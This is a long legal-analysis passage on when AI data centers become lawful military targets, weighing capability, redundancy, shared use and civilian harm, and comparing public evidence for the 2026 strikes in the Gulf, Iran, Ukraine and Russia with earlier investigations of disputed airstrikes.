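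The two sides come closest to agreeing on contracts. Opinio Juris also gives a facility "explicitly contracted to host future military AI" as an example of purpose. Under either view, a reasonable commander might rely on a contract that names a building and a starting date, because it is evidence of a plan for that building. A general contract with a cloud company is much weaker evidence.

Views on which facts make an AI data center a lawful target differ most on capability. An attacker can prove capability with little more than a list of equipment, which the owner may have published to attract customers, but proving intended use requires evidence of the enemy's decisions, such as an order, a plan or a contract for the site. Most large AI data centers have processors that could run military software. An outsider could easily confirm this about a particular site, but it would be equally true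 of a site that no army ever meant to use. The owner could answer a claim about planned use by opening its contracts to inspection, but it has no comparable answer to the claim that its machines could run an army's software.

Alcala and Nasu give a practical reason for their approach. A workshop can switch its 3D printers from prosthetic limbs to fighter-jet parts by loading a different file. A data center can change its work in the same way, so an attacker that waits for proof of military use may get that proof too late. The explainer accepts that an attacker need not wait if it is highly confident of the enemy's plans, but warns that if the mere possibility of military use were enough, the number of targets would be "astronomical."

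Alcala and Nasu reject any presumption that data centers are targetable. They require commanders to assess in good faith that a data center contributes to military action and that its loss would bring a definite advantage. But if capability alone can establish the contribution, the protection of civilian sites depends almost entirely on how strictly commanders assess the advantage. Under the broad view, Ukraine might argue that Russia's new power to requisition a tenth of private data centers' capacity gives all those data centers a military purpose. Ukraine would need evidence that the Russian army was going to use a particular building if the strict view applied.

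### Copies and spare capacity

Three legal analyses disagree about how copies at other sites affect the military advantage:

- Alcala and Nasu think that copies may remove the definite advantage. The site would then not be a military objective at all.
- Just Security's analysis holds that an attack on one of several copies still brings a definite advantage, but a limited one. The copies therefore matter mainly for proportionality.
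- UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, states that the assessment of advantage must be independent of any redundancy.

Suppose only an army uses a data center, the building has no staff or civilians nearby, and the army keeps full copies elsewhere of everything stored in it. An attack could be unlawful on the first view because it would be pointless, but it would probably be lawful on the second because there is almost no civilian harm to weigh against the small gain. The two views would often agree about a building full of hospital systems, where even a definite advantage might be too small to justify the harm.

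UNIDIR's position is hard to reconcile with the treaty, which measures advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time," because those circumstances include copies stored elsewhere. UNIDIR does not give its reasons, but one might be that an army could otherwise make all its sites immune by copying its files to each one. Just Security's approach avoids that result while still taking the copies into account.

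Counting copies is not enough for AI, because a second copy of a model is useless without processors to run it, whereas a second copy of a stored photograph fully replaces the first. According to the analysis, disabling a center with advanced AI processors would therefore probably bring a considerable advantage, and destroying stored data that exists in several places a minimal one. An attacker needs to know how much spare capacity the army has and how quickly it can move the work elsewhere. The army and its provider hold those figures, so an attacker without access to their plans can only estimate them. Outsiders may learn something from how soon services resume after a strike, but the legal test is what the attacker could have expected beforehand.

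### Three sites with one workload

Suppose an army uses a model to find vehicles in drone footage and needs to process 180 images a second. It divides the work among three data centers.

| Site | Military work | Civilian users | Effect of losing only this site |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| North | Processes 100 images a second in a separate building | None in that building | Capacity falls to 100 a second for an hour, until East takes over |
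| South | Processes 100 images a second in a shared building | A hospital group and a bank | The same as for North |
| East | Holds a copy of the model and can process 100 images a second an hour after another site fails | A university | No immediate effect |

Losing North leaves the army 80 images a second short for an hour, or 288,000 images. If the attacker's troops have to cross open ground during that hour, the advantage is definite under all three views. If nothing is planned for that hour, North might be a civilian object under Alcala and Nasu's reasoning, even though only the army uses it. Under Just Security's analysis, the advantage would be limited, with little civilian harm to weigh against it. UNIDIR would disregard East, so the attacker could treat the loss as lasting.

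Losing South would weaken the army as much as losing North, but it would also affect the hospitals. The attacker must consider other targets that would achieve the same effect with less risk to civilians, so it should normally choose North.

East is not running anything for the army, but the model stored there may count as present military use. A written plan to move the army's work there would be good evidence of purpose, even on the strict view. If the attacker knows only that East has suitable processors, the case depends on whether capability alone is enough to make it a lawful target.

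An attacker planning to disable all three sites would want to count the advantage of disabling the whole system. According to Just Security's explainer, the attacker must assess each object separately, but this leaves open whether the circumstances it considers may include its strikes on the other sites. If they may not, then by Alcala and Nasu's reasoning, an army with enough spare sites could make all of them immune from lawful attack, even if striking them together would stop the work completely.

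### Buildings with military and civilian users

In the explainer's example, an army uses only some of the tanks at a fuel depot, and the others remain civilian. The dispute is about a single building, such as South, that the army and civilians share.

According to Just Security's analysis, the United States and Israel treat the whole building as the military objective, at least where an attacker cannot damage one part without damaging the rest. Under this view, the attacker does not have to count the destruction of the civilian servers inside as civilian harm. It still has to count injuries to people in the building, damage to neighboring civilian objects and foreseeable physical harm elsewhere.

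The ICRC is the best-known supporter of the other view. It accepts that the building is a military objective, but requires the attacker to count damage to its civilian parts and to take feasible precautions to reduce it. Those parts would include any servers that the attacker could identify as solely civilian. If the attacker could disable only the military servers, for instance by a cyber operation, it would have to consider doing that instead. (The analysis appeared in March 2026, before the ICRC's *The Concept of Military Objective under International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a report on the definition published on 1 December.)

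The explainer supports a minority position that gives civilian parts of a building more protection. Under this position, if an attacker can identify and strike only the part in military use, the rest of the building remains a civilian object, so the attacker may not aim at it.

Opinio Juris goes further and argues that a physical attack on a shared data center may be indiscriminate, because explosives cannot target individual servers. An attack is indiscriminate if the attacker does not direct it at a specific military objective or cannot limit its effects as the law requires. According to the explainer, most lawyers accept that the whole building is the objective. On that view, an attack on the building is directed at a specific objective, so the argument can succeed only on the ground that the attack's effects cannot be limited. That ground leads back to proportionality.

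The ICRC's view requires the attacker to know more about the building, because the attacker has to determine which servers civilians use. Only the provider is likely to know that, and even the provider may not be able to identify many purely civilian machines. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) explains that military and civilian data may be on the same physical equipment, kept apart by access controls and virtual separation. If every server might do some military work in the course of a day, the two views could lead to similar results.

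### Lost data and lost services

The servers are objects, but lawyers disagree about whether the data on them is an object too. The first *Tallinn Manual* (2013) reports that most of its experts thought it was not. They relied on the ICRC's 1987 commentary, which describes an object as something "visible and tangible." A minority objected that this view would let an attacker delete valuable civilian records without breaking the rules on targeting.

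In *Military Objectives 2.0*, Mačák (2015) takes the minority view that data is an object. He argues that people can alter and destroy it, and that the treaty's wording, context and purpose support this reading. Tax records would then be civilian objects, while weapons logs could be military objectives.

If data is an object, the loss of civilian files, such as those Yandex's cloud business could not restore, is damage in its own right, and an attacker must count any such loss it should expect when it assesses proportionality. Otherwise, the loss matters only through its consequences, such as a doctor giving a patient the wrong drug because the records are gone. Treating data as an object can also expose a building to attack. UNIDIR points out that if military data is itself a military objective, an attacker might claim the right to destroy the equipment that holds it.

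Lawyers also disagree about whether a system's failure to work counts as harm if it causes more than inconvenience but nobody suffers physically. The loss of a hospital's scheduling system might count only if patients missed treatment and became ill.

The ICRC has treated such losses as a serious danger to civilians. Its *Preventing ICT Threats to Civilian Populations in Times of Armed Conflict* (2026) describes cyber operations that disabled essential services, including attacks on energy systems that left hundreds of thousands of people without power. But the loss of an essential service does not automatically count as damage under the treaty. In April 2026, an article on the ICRC's law blog still listed operations that disable systems without physical damage, and the protection of civilian data, among the issues needing closer examination. In July, the ICRC urged states at UN talks in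 New York to develop a shared understanding of how the law applies to cyber operations, according to CADE's *ICRC calls for stronger application of international humanitarian law to cyber operations*.

The law gives extra protection from attack to objects indispensable to civilians' survival, traditionally things like food and drinking-water installations. Opinio Juris suggests that this protection could extend to the software that manages them. In Kuwait, for example, which gets about 90% of its drinking water from desalination, attacking a data center that controlled the plants would be much more serious than attacking one that ran shopping sites.

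Hospitals and water companies know which systems they need but may not know which building runs them, while their provider knows the building but may not know what the software is for. An attacker can learn some of this from public records and internet measurements, but may have trouble learning more because, according to Just Security's analysis, data centers' cybersecurity usually hides which services they host.

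Hickey and colleagues advise companies to tell potential adversaries that their sites are civilian and what harm an attack might cause. An attacker that received this notice would find it harder to claim that it could not have foreseen the harm. Hickey and colleagues also describe the ICRC's work on a "digital emblem," a cryptographically secured marker for the systems of hospitals and certain humanitarian organizations. The emblem would show an attacker that protected systems were present, but it would not settle the status of a building that also served an army.

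### The defender's duty to separate

Much of this uncertainty arises when an army puts its workload in a shared building. Buzatu warns that this makes civilian infrastructure a more plausible target and harm to civilians harder to contain. Article 58 of Protocol I requires the defender to protect civilians from the effects of attacks. This duty includes separating military objectives from the civilian population as far as possible, as Diakonia's *IHL principle of precautions in attack* explains. A similar customary duty binds states outside the treaty.

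Just Security's analysis suggests three ways to apply the duty to data centers. An army can use its own facilities, as South Korea does with its Defense Integrated Data Center. North Korea's 2017 attack on that center did not affect civilian data or services. An army that needs a commercial provider can keep its classified work in physically separate units, such as the self-contained modular data centers that Amazon supplies to the US Defense Department. If it has to share a building, it can at least choose one that doesn't support critical civilian services such as health care and banking.

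Lawyers disagree about whether states must physically separate military and civilian data centers. Opinio Juris argues that they must, and compares a shared center to a munitions factory in a residential area. UNIDIR treats the need for strict physical separation as an open question. What counts as feasible depends partly on the success of military operations. Israel has argued that commercial clouds give it storage and advanced processors that state-owned centers could not provide.

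Hickey and colleagues doubt that many companies can currently separate military from civilian work. A government may buy the same commercial service as everyone else, in which case the provider can isolate the government's use only at the level of the individual user. They suggest that companies consider labeling military workloads or routing them through separate equipment. Labels could help a provider keep military work off a hospital's systems, but an enemy would have little reason to trust the labels unless someone outside the company could check them.

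Separation also makes an army's building easier to identify as a military objective, because only the army uses it. But the duty to separate is meant to prevent an army from sharing a building with civilians to avoid this. If an army fails to separate its work, the attacker must still verify the target and weigh civilian harm.

In an August 2026 post on the ICRC's law blog, Grigaitė argues that states should consider future civilian harm when they choose sites for military objectives in peacetime. Her example is a planned army training area in Lithuania. In its explanatory note, the government appeared to count only residents inside the proposed boundary, where there were reportedly twelve residential buildings and one commercial one. It gave no information about population density outside the site or about nearby critical infrastructure. She concludes that nobody can tell from the note whether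 the planners fully considered their obligations. A government that moves military AI into a commercial data center could leave a better record by documenting which civilian services share the building and why it could not use another building.

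## The 2026 strikes on data centers: official claims and public evidence

In 2026, attackers hit data centers in the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain, Iran, Ukraine and Russia. Most gave a reason in public, usually in a sentence or two, but none appears to have released evidence that an enemy army was using a particular building. Outsiders have had to compare those statements with what the owners admitted and what others could see or measure.

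### Iran's attacks on Amazon

On 1 March, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates. Soon afterwards, another drone damaged a third center, in Bahrain, apparently by hitting something nearby. The drone may have narrowly missed the center or been aimed at a different target.

English-language outlets have given two versions of Iranian state television's explanation for the attacks. Just Security quotes it as saying that the Revolutionary Guards attacked "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence activities. The Intercept reported that the aim was to highlight that role. Under the first wording, Iran would be admitting that it did not yet know the centers' role, rather than claiming to know it. One translated verb is too little evidence to condemn Iran. Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt, who wrote Just Security's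 analysis, object to the stated aim, but they think it more likely that Iran attacked because the United States or another enemy might have been using the centers.

Neither version specifies which armed force was using the centers or for what, and Iran does not seem to have offered evidence for its claim. In its later threats, Iran selected targets by owner. On 11 March Tasnim, a semi-official news agency, listed dozens of sites in the region, including Microsoft and Google data centers, as "Enemy Technology Infrastructure." On 31 March state media announced that Iran would target American companies and named twelve, according to the article published by Georgia Tech. A drone reportedly hit an Amazon center in Bahrain the next day, and on 2 April state media claimed an attack on an Oracle center in Dubai.

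Amazon reported structural damage, power problems and water damage from firefighting. In September it said it was "unable to restore access to the resources and data" that customers had kept only at two of the sites. Mint's *Decoded* (2026) reports that most customers had used copies to resume work in other regions.

These disclosures described the damage but not who had been using the machines. Klonowska and Schmitt found no public information on whether the strikes had hampered any army. Most discussion has focused on the US military, but Iran's bombardment also started armed conflicts with the Emirates and Bahrain, so a data center could have become a military objective by doing work for either country's forces. The US rule on keeping government data in the country makes American use of the Gulf sites less likely, but it does not apply to Emirati or Bahraini forces.

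### The strikes in Tehran

On 11 March a missile hit a data center in Tehran belonging to the state-run Bank Sepah. SMEX, a digital-rights organization, cites civil society reports that US and Israeli forces struck at least two data centers in the city, one reportedly linked to the Revolutionary Guards. Neither government appears to have explained the strikes or released evidence about the buildings.

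The reported link to the Guards matters more than the state's ownership of a bank, because the Guards are an armed force. But an outsider would need to know what the link consisted of. The center was very probably a military objective if the Guards were using its machines to run communications or choose targets, but probably not if a company they owned was hosting shops' websites there. In the Bank Sepah case, it is not even certain who fired the missile.

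### Russia's strikes on Ukrainian data centers

On 23 September a Russian attack damaged a Kyiv data center that housed equipment belonging to the internet provider UTELS. The attack disrupted internet access for around 100,000 households, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Why Russia's war on Ukraine's data centers could backfire on Moscow* (2026). Another Ukrainian company, MiroHost, lost its Kyiv data center the same day. Its president told the journalist Stokel-Walker (2026) that its staff were in a shelter elsewhere.

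Russia's Ministry of Defense went on to announce many such strikes. Sputnik, the Russian state news agency, counted five data centers and six strikes in the ministry's October reports (*Russian Armed Forces Hit 5 Ukrainian Data Centers*, 2026). On 22 November the ministry claimed that drones had hit the server rooms of a data center called MKM Telecom (Vesti.ru, *Российские "Герани" поразили серверные помещения украинского ЦОД "МКМ Телеком"*). It claimed a strike on a regional data center in Dnipro on 2 December and one in Vyshhorod, near Kyiv, two days later.

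The ministry usually adds a phrase about what the building did for Ukraine's forces. On 30 September it described the De Novo center in Kyiv as a main point for exchanging internet traffic in the interests of the Ukrainian armed forces (Sputnik's *Russia Hits De Novo Data Processing Center Working for Ukrainian Military* (2026)). The Russian technology site CNews collected other examples in CNews' *Поражен крупный центр обработки данных ВСУ* (2026). According to the ministry:

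- New-Telco exchanged internet traffic for Ukraine's defense ministry.
- United DC handled international communications for Ukraine's intelligence services.
- A center that the ministry called "ATM Ukrsibbank," after a commercial bank, collected, processed and stored intelligence.
- Centers belonging to Vodafone and Omega Telecom gave the armed forces high-speed internet.
- The Dnipro center gave them communications and internet access for processing intelligence and satellite images.

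Some of these claims would matter legally if true, because processing intelligence contributes to military action. But the ministry appears to have shown no evidence for them, and they are hard to test. The claim about supplying an army with internet access, for example, describes something almost any telecommunications company in a country at war might do. It does not indicate whether the army relied on that building or could switch to another provider in minutes.

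Russian accounts also differ about De Novo. The ministry described it as a point for exchanging traffic, but CNews reported that the Ukrainian army used the center to process intelligence. It may have done both. The two functions would contribute differently to the war, and stopping each would bring a different military advantage. An outsider cannot tell which function, if either, Russian commanders had in mind when they chose the target.

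The ministry describes nearly everything it hits as having a military use. Its report of 2 December, which m24.ru's *ВС РФ поразили региональный дата-центр в Днепре* summarizes, covered the Dnipro data center and several other targets. The ministry said that two logistics centers stored military cargo, a gas facility supplied arms factories, a locomotive was pulling military freight and a ship was carrying dual-use goods. Each description may have been accurate. But if the ministry describes every target this way, its description of a particular data center is little help in judging whether that center was a military objective.

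Russian commentators have described broader aims. Rustem Klupov, a retired military intelligence colonel, said that such strikes were meant to disrupt the infrastructure supporting the state, the military and the economy, and he expected them to affect Ukraine's approach to negotiations (Sputnik's *Russia Strikes Data Centers to Cripple Digital Backbone of Ukraine’s Military Command* (2026)). Yuri Knutov, a historian of air defense, said that Russia wanted to deprive Ukraine of Starlink satellite terminals and limit its use of Maven Smart System, a military AI platform. Vesti.ru's *Армия России поразила в Киевской области ЦОД, задействованный в интересах ВСУ* reported his remarks with news of the Vyshhorod strike, but he was discussing the whole campaign and did not say that either system was in that building.

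Neither man spoke for the ministry. The ministry itself dismissively called its campaign a "digital detox," according to Taralej's *Центровете за данни*, an article on a Bulgarian site. If the ministry used the phrase, it was presumably joking about people losing the internet, which would fit a campaign to pressure civilians better than one against military computing. Tetiana Trach of the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, told the Kyiv Independent that the strikes were part of a wider Russian effort to damage Ukraine's economy and make civilian life harder. Evidence about the campaign's purpose makes the ministry's claims less believable, but it does not disprove any one of them, because an attacker with that aim can still hit a military objective.

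Outsiders could confirm many of the effects on civilians. CNews reported that several internet and hosting companies had trouble providing services after Russia struck an office of the mobile operator Kyivstar and the Parkovy telecommunications center in Kyiv. But outsiders do not know whether Ukrainian forces were using any of these buildings, and Ukraine has good reason to keep that secret.

### Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers

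Ukraine's campaign began on 8 October with a strike on the Yandex data center at Sasovo. Its drones hit a second Yandex site in Kaluga the next day and a third in Vladimir on 11 October. On 14 October they struck a data center that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was building at Balakovo in the Saratov region, and on 18 October they struck one belonging to the social media company VK. Other tallies are higher. *Удари по російських дата-центрах* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, counts six sites belonging to those three companies. TechRadar's *Ukrainian drone strikes hit Russian data centers across six regions* (2026) adds a facility associated with Russia's Federal Tax Service.

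Zelensky gave retaliation as the reason. He said there were details he could not disclose, and he said of the Sasovo strike, "We always respond in kind." A senior official told Politico anonymously that Ukraine had wanted to show Russia it could do the same (Russi, in *Data Center Strikes*). Zelensky also claimed afterwards that the strikes had made social networks less "toxic," referring to reports that Russian automated accounts had stopped posting.

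Journalists have offered reasons for the strikes that would matter more legally. Russi wrote that Ukraine was trying to disrupt military planning and communications. According to LB.ua, Russian data centers coordinate military supplies, process intelligence and carry communications. But that claim was about Russian data centers in general, and nobody could check it against the five or six buildings that Ukraine hit. Ukraine's government does not appear to have said publicly which military work it stopped at any of them.

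The owners confirmed most of the strikes but gave few details. Yandex said the Vladimir center had shut down completely. Sberbank acknowledged the attack at Balakovo but said its services were working normally. VK did the same, although users reported disruptions on Downdetector, a site that collects such complaints.

Of the year's strikes, those on Yandex came closest to attacks on AI computing. Sasovo housed two of the company's three supercomputers and Vladimir the third, according to TechRadar's *Yandex users may have lost their data for good following Ukraine strikes* (2026). Samuel Bendett, an American expert on Russian military technology, told Kyiv Independent that the strikes would set Russian AI development back significantly. Yandex's press office, which had obvious reasons to play down the damage, later claimed that the drones had not damaged any of the supercomputers and that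 the company had moved all three to new sites (UA.News' *Russian botnets quickly resumed operations after attacks on Yandex data centers*).

The supercomputers' workloads are unknown. Bendett said that Russia's military AI programs had traditionally been separate from commercial ones but drew on some of the same computing resources, advanced chips and civilian specialists. Their dependence "could be quite substantial," he said. His account is better evidence than a general assertion because he studies the subject and describes how damage to Yandex might hurt the army. But it does not show that either Yandex site was running or training anything for the army in October.

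The Sberbank data center was still under construction and had no customers yet, so Ukraine could hardly have treated it as a military objective because of its present use. Ukraine would have needed good evidence of a planned military use. Putin signed his requisitioning decree nearly three weeks after the strike, so the plan behind it could have supplied that evidence only if Ukraine's intelligence services had learned of it in advance.

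### The attackers' claims compared

The table lists each attacker's public claims about the buildings. Drone footage and photographs of burning buildings do not count as evidence here, because they show that the attacker hit something but not what the building was for.

| Attacker and target | Military user named? | Function named? | Evidence of military use shown? | Reason given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
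| Iran: Amazon, Emirates and Bahrain | No, only "the enemy" | Only military and intelligence support in general | None reported | To identify or highlight the sites' role |
| United States or Israel: Tehran | No | No | None reported | None reported |
| Russia: De Novo, Kyiv | Ukrainian armed forces | Exchanging internet traffic | None reported | Military use |
| Russia: "ATM Ukrsibbank," Kyiv | Ukrainian armed forces | Collecting, processing and storing intelligence | None reported | Military use |
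| Russia: United DC | Ukrainian intelligence services | International communications | None reported | Military use |
| Russia: Dnipro | Ukrainian armed forces | Communications and internet for intelligence work | None reported | Military use |
| Ukraine: Yandex, Sasovo, Kaluga and Vladimir | No | No | None reported | Retaliation; Zelensky later mentioned less "toxic" social networks |
| Ukraine: Sberbank, Balakovo | No | No | None reported | None reported for this site, though it followed the Yandex strikes |

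Russia gave the most specific reasons, and they are the kind that could make a data center a lawful target. But a ministry can easily make such a claim without intelligence to support it, and with little risk of being proved wrong. Ukraine's official reasons would not make a data center a lawful target even if they were true, but Ukraine may have had better intelligence than Russia and said less about it. So although Russia made the more relevant claim, the statements don't show which government chose its targets more carefully.

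### Retaliation and propaganda

Retaliation for what Russia did in Kyiv does not show what Yandex's machines were doing in Sasovo. The treaty bans reprisals against civilian objects, so retaliation cannot make up for the lack of that information. Zelensky's remark is still evidence of what Ukraine meant to hit. It also suggests that Ukraine may have chosen its targets because they resembled those Russia had hit, which is a poor substitute for checking what each one did.

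The argument about propaganda at least concerns the building's use. After the Yandex strikes, X users reported a sharp drop in posts from bots that pushed pro-Russian messages. But Kubo Mačák, a scholar of the law of armed conflict, told Politico that hosting bots or propaganda accounts does not by itself make a data center a lawful target (UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex data centers caused disruptions in Russia*). Persuading foreign voters or demoralizing readers in Kyiv does not ordinarily help an army fight. If the same servers also carried orders to troops, that use would make the data center a lawful target.

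The supposed benefit was also short-lived. LB.ua reported that analysts at CAT-UA had seen less activity from coordinated bot networks. But Anait Khoperia, acting head of Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation, said that networks aimed at foreign audiences had recovered in about 12 hours and those aimed at Ukrainians within two days. Her center recorded 2,231 posts from suspicious accounts on 9 October, 4,585 on 10 October and 4,711 on 11 October, which was more than before the first strike. In *Ukrainian drones hit Russian data centers, disrupting Russian apps and services*, Tom's Hardware reported that the American internet company Cloudflare had also found that malicious traffic had moved from Yandex to other hosts. Even if reducing propaganda counted as a military advantage, an attacker would have had trouble showing that the advantage was definite. The legal test is the advantage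 expected before the attack, so Ukraine could argue that it had expected a longer interruption. After the Sasovo strike, however, it would have had less reason to expect one from hitting more Yandex sites.

### The target at Sasovo

The intended target of the Sasovo strike was uncertain at first, because a sanctioned machine-tool plant, Sasta, is on the same grounds as the Yandex data center. When the Kyiv Independent first reported the strike, neither the Ukrainian military nor the regional authorities had confirmed it, and Yandex had acknowledged only an "incident" and problems with its power supply.

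Zelensky's comments later that day and the attacks on two more Yandex sites within the next three days are good reasons to think that Ukraine meant to hit the Yandex data center. They do not rule out the plant as a second target, and a president explaining a popular operation may not list everything his forces were aiming at.

The legal questions depend on whether Ukraine was attacking the plant, the data center, or both. If it was attacking only the plant, the damage to the data center was incidental. Ukraine would have had to show that the plant was a military objective and weigh the harm it expected to the data center against the advantage of hitting the plant. If it was attacking only the data center, the plant's work for arms manufacturers would be irrelevant, because an object does not become a military objective by being next to one. If it was attacking both, it needed a separate justification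 for each.

The British sanctions are modest evidence about the plant. A government that imposes sanctions has concluded that a company supports Russia's defense sector, but it has not assessed whether destroying a particular workshop would bring a definite military advantage. The sanctions are not evidence about the data center, which belongs to another company. A map of where the drones landed would be more informative. Several hits on the server halls and none on the workshops would suggest that Ukraine was aiming at the data center, although drones also miss and air defenses knock them off course. Investigators would have the same difficulty inferring the target in Bahrain, where the nearby impact might have been a near miss or a hit on something else.

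### What public evidence can and cannot reach

Outage reports are the most common evidence, but they are an unreliable measure of physical damage. MiroHost lost its whole center in Kyiv, yet only about one customer in twenty was affected, because the company had reserved enough computing capacity in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia. At Balakovo, Ukrainian drones hit a building that was not yet providing any services. Outages can also take time to appear. On the morning of the Sasovo strike, outage monitors showed no widespread failure of Yandex's main consumer services, but at about 4 p.m. disruptions spread across many parts of the Russian internet, and people could not reach services including Google and the Russian Railways website.

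Company notices are more precise about time and place than about harm. Yandex Cloud reported trouble from about 1:31 a.m. in one of its "availability zones," the groups of machines among which customers can spread their work. The notice did not mention drones, but outsiders could use it to match the strike to a particular part of the cloud. Yandex also published the share of customer data that it could not restore after three strikes, but it did not disclose how many customers had lost data or how much each site had lost. The law requires an attacker to weigh the civilian harm expected from each attack, so a combined figure cannot show whether any one strike caused excessive harm. Even a figure for one site would show only the harm that occurred, not the harm the attacker should have expected.

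Satellite images and fire maps can show when and where a building burned, as NASA's did at Sasovo. They can also show whether nearby buildings were hit, which helps in judging what the intended target was, but they cannot show whose files were on the machines that burned.

Contracts and product descriptions sometimes show where military work is done. The Intercept reported that Microsoft reserves two of its cloud regions (groups of data centers) exclusively for the US Defense Department and has disclosed roughly where they are, so an outsider could reasonably conclude that the buildings there serve the military. Amazon also has regions for the department alone but does not publish where their data centers are. Google says that the Pentagon uses both its general public cloud and separate networks that are not connected to the public internet. The public record is therefore clearer about sites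 that only a military uses than about shared sites, which are the ones people argue about. Google executives had worried internally that even they would be unable to tell how Israel's military was using the company's cloud.

Network measurement revealed some of what Yandex's machines were doing. Cloudflare saw malicious traffic leave Yandex's cloud, stop after the strikes and then return from the same technical sources through other Russian hosts. This traffic was visible because bots have to contact the public internet to work. An army that trains a model or analyzes drone footage can use private connections, which a company like Cloudflare would not see. The method also identifies a hosting company more readily than a building. It detected propaganda activity, which does not by itself make a data center a target, but it would probably miss most of the military uses that might make it one.

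The sequence of targets is also public evidence. The Lieber Institute's *Wildberries and the Unit of Analysis in Targeting Law* considers a cyber operation that disrupted payments and customer service at Wildberries, a Russian retailer. Ukraine had allegedly bombed the company's warehouses for supplying drone parts, but payment systems have nothing to do with drone parts. Because the operation was announced as part of the same campaign as the strikes, the article infers that the campaign was aimed at the company as a whole. The same reasoning applies to the strikes on three Yandex sites in four days, and even more clearly to Iran's threats against named American companies. An attacker that strikes one owner's buildings in succession may be choosing them by owner, although the law requires a separate assessment of each building. But a company's sites may all serve an army, so the pattern justifies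 asking for an explanation of each strike without proving that the attacker lacked one.

### What legal experts concluded

Klonowska and Schmitt wrote in March that Iran's strikes on the Amazon data centers violated the ban on attacking civilian objects if no army was using the centers and none was almost certain to use them later. They did not decide whether an army had been using the centers, because the public facts did not settle it. They also left open how much doubt Iran had and whether it was enough to make the attacks indiscriminate. Even if the centers were military objectives, they thought too little was known about the civilian harm and the military advantage to judge definitively whether the strikes were lawful. For the same reason, they declined to judge whether the United States and its partners had done enough to keep military work away from civilian systems.

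Two lawyers who spoke to The Intercept differed on how much weight to give contracts. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a visiting professor at Harvard, considered a data center targetable if it supports the Pentagon's joint cloud contract. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz of the Asser Institute in The Hague thought legality depended on whether the specific facility was serving military operations "at the specific moment." Under Kalpouzos's view, an attacker has a simpler fact to prove, but nobody has publicly shown even that the Gulf sites supported the contract.

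*Data Centers as Military Objectives* (Milanovic and Schmitt, 2026), published by Just Security on 29 October, examined four questions of international law raised by the Russian and Ukrainian strikes, and the justifications on both sides. Michael Schmitt also analyzed the Amazon strikes with Klonowska and wrote Just Security's explainer on when civilian infrastructure becomes a lawful target. Because he worked on all three pieces, their agreement on a point of law does not amount to three independent opinions.

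Commenting on the Yandex strikes, Mačák said there might be grounds for treating a data center as a military objective if it was known to store military intelligence or run AI tools for military purposes. He rejected the argument about bots outright because doing so required no further information about the sites. UA.News' summary of his comments does not include a conclusion about whether Yandex's data centers met the conditions.

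Joseph Jarnecki of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense think tank, went further and told Politico that attacks of this kind "likely" violate the law of armed conflict. Russi quotes him as adding that such attacks pose a serious risk at a time when people increasingly rely on digital services. That reliance is a good reason to expect civilian harm, and so to doubt that the strikes were proportionate, but it cannot show that the buildings were civilian objects. Jarnecki also called a violation likely rather than established. In Ukraine's case, his conclusion would follow if Zelensky had named all the reasons for the attacks, because neither retaliation nor reducing bot activity would have given a commander grounds to believe that a Yandex center was a military objective. It might not follow if the details he withheld included reliable intelligence that the Russian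 army was using the machines.

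## Investigations after disputed strikes

Jarnecki's conclusion about the Yandex strikes might change if someone could read Ukraine's target file. After some strikes in earlier wars, journalists, prosecutors or military investigators gained access to the ruins, the records or both, and could compare their findings with the attacker's announcement. Most of those strikes were American and none hit a data center, but in those cases too the attacker justified the strike by claiming that a building was serving the enemy.

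### Every strike in three Iraqi districts

Khan and Gopal (2017), in *The Uncounted*, compared the US-led coalition's account of its air war against the Islamic State (ISIS) with what they found at nearly 150 bombed sites in northern Iraq. They selected 103 of the sites systematically, by going to every place that an airstrike had hit during ISIS control in the centers of two towns, Shura and Qaiyara, and in Aden, a crowded district of eastern Mosul. They interviewed witnesses, dug for bomb fragments, compared satellite images and mapped the houses where ISIS members had lived.

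Iraq's air force had bombed the same places, so Khan and Gopal had to work out who had carried out each strike. Coalition analysts in Qatar compared the coordinates with their log and classed a site as a "probable" coalition strike if the log recorded a strike within 50 meters. Khan and Gopal also tried a wider limit.

| Distance from a logged coalition strike | Strikes | Strikes that killed civilians | Civilians killed |
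| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 50 meters | 30 | 6 | At least 21 |
| Up to 600 meters | 65 | 15 | At least 54 |

With either limit, about one strike in five killed a civilian, 31 times the rate the coalition had acknowledged. The coalition had acknowledged civilian deaths in 89 of more than 14,000 strikes in Iraq, or one in 157.

The exact multiple is uncertain because the sample was small, with six strikes out of 30. If the 30 had been chosen at random, a standard calculation would put the true rate between about 10% and 37%. But they all came from three built-up areas, whereas the coalition's figure covered the whole country and presumably included many strikes on positions with no houses nearby. Khan and Gopal thought their sample was more likely to understate the harm, because it left out western Mosul and everything after December 2016, when more ground commanders gained the power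 to call in aircraft. Even a rate of 10% would be about 15 times the official one.

Khan and Gopal also found errors in the coalition's log. An officer told them that the coalition had "100 percent accountability" for where its weapons landed. Coalition analysts thought it unlikely that the coalition had struck Qaiyara's water-sanitation plant, because the nearest logged strike was 600 meters away. Khan and Gopal then found that the coalition itself had posted a video of a direct hit on the plant. The coalition most often rejected allegations because it had no record of a strike at that place and time.

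About a third of the deadly strikes appeared to have had an ISIS target nearby. Khan and Gopal could find none near about half, but that does not prove there had never been one. They traced the informant who had called in a strike that hit a house near Qaiyara's rail yard. He had seen an ISIS mortar under some trees and sent the coordinates, but the mortar was gone by the time the coalition acted, so a visit to the ruins could not have revealed that it had been there.

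On 20 September 2015 the US-led coalition bombed the homes of Basim Razzo and his brother in Mosul, killing Razzo's wife, daughter, brother and nephew. The coalition posted a video of the strike with a caption identifying the target as a car-bomb factory. More than a year later, a freedom of information request produced a dozen partly redacted pages from an internal investigation, which described the target as an ISIS command center. The coalition's source had apparently passed on old information and confused the houses with a nearby compound that ISIS had once occupied.

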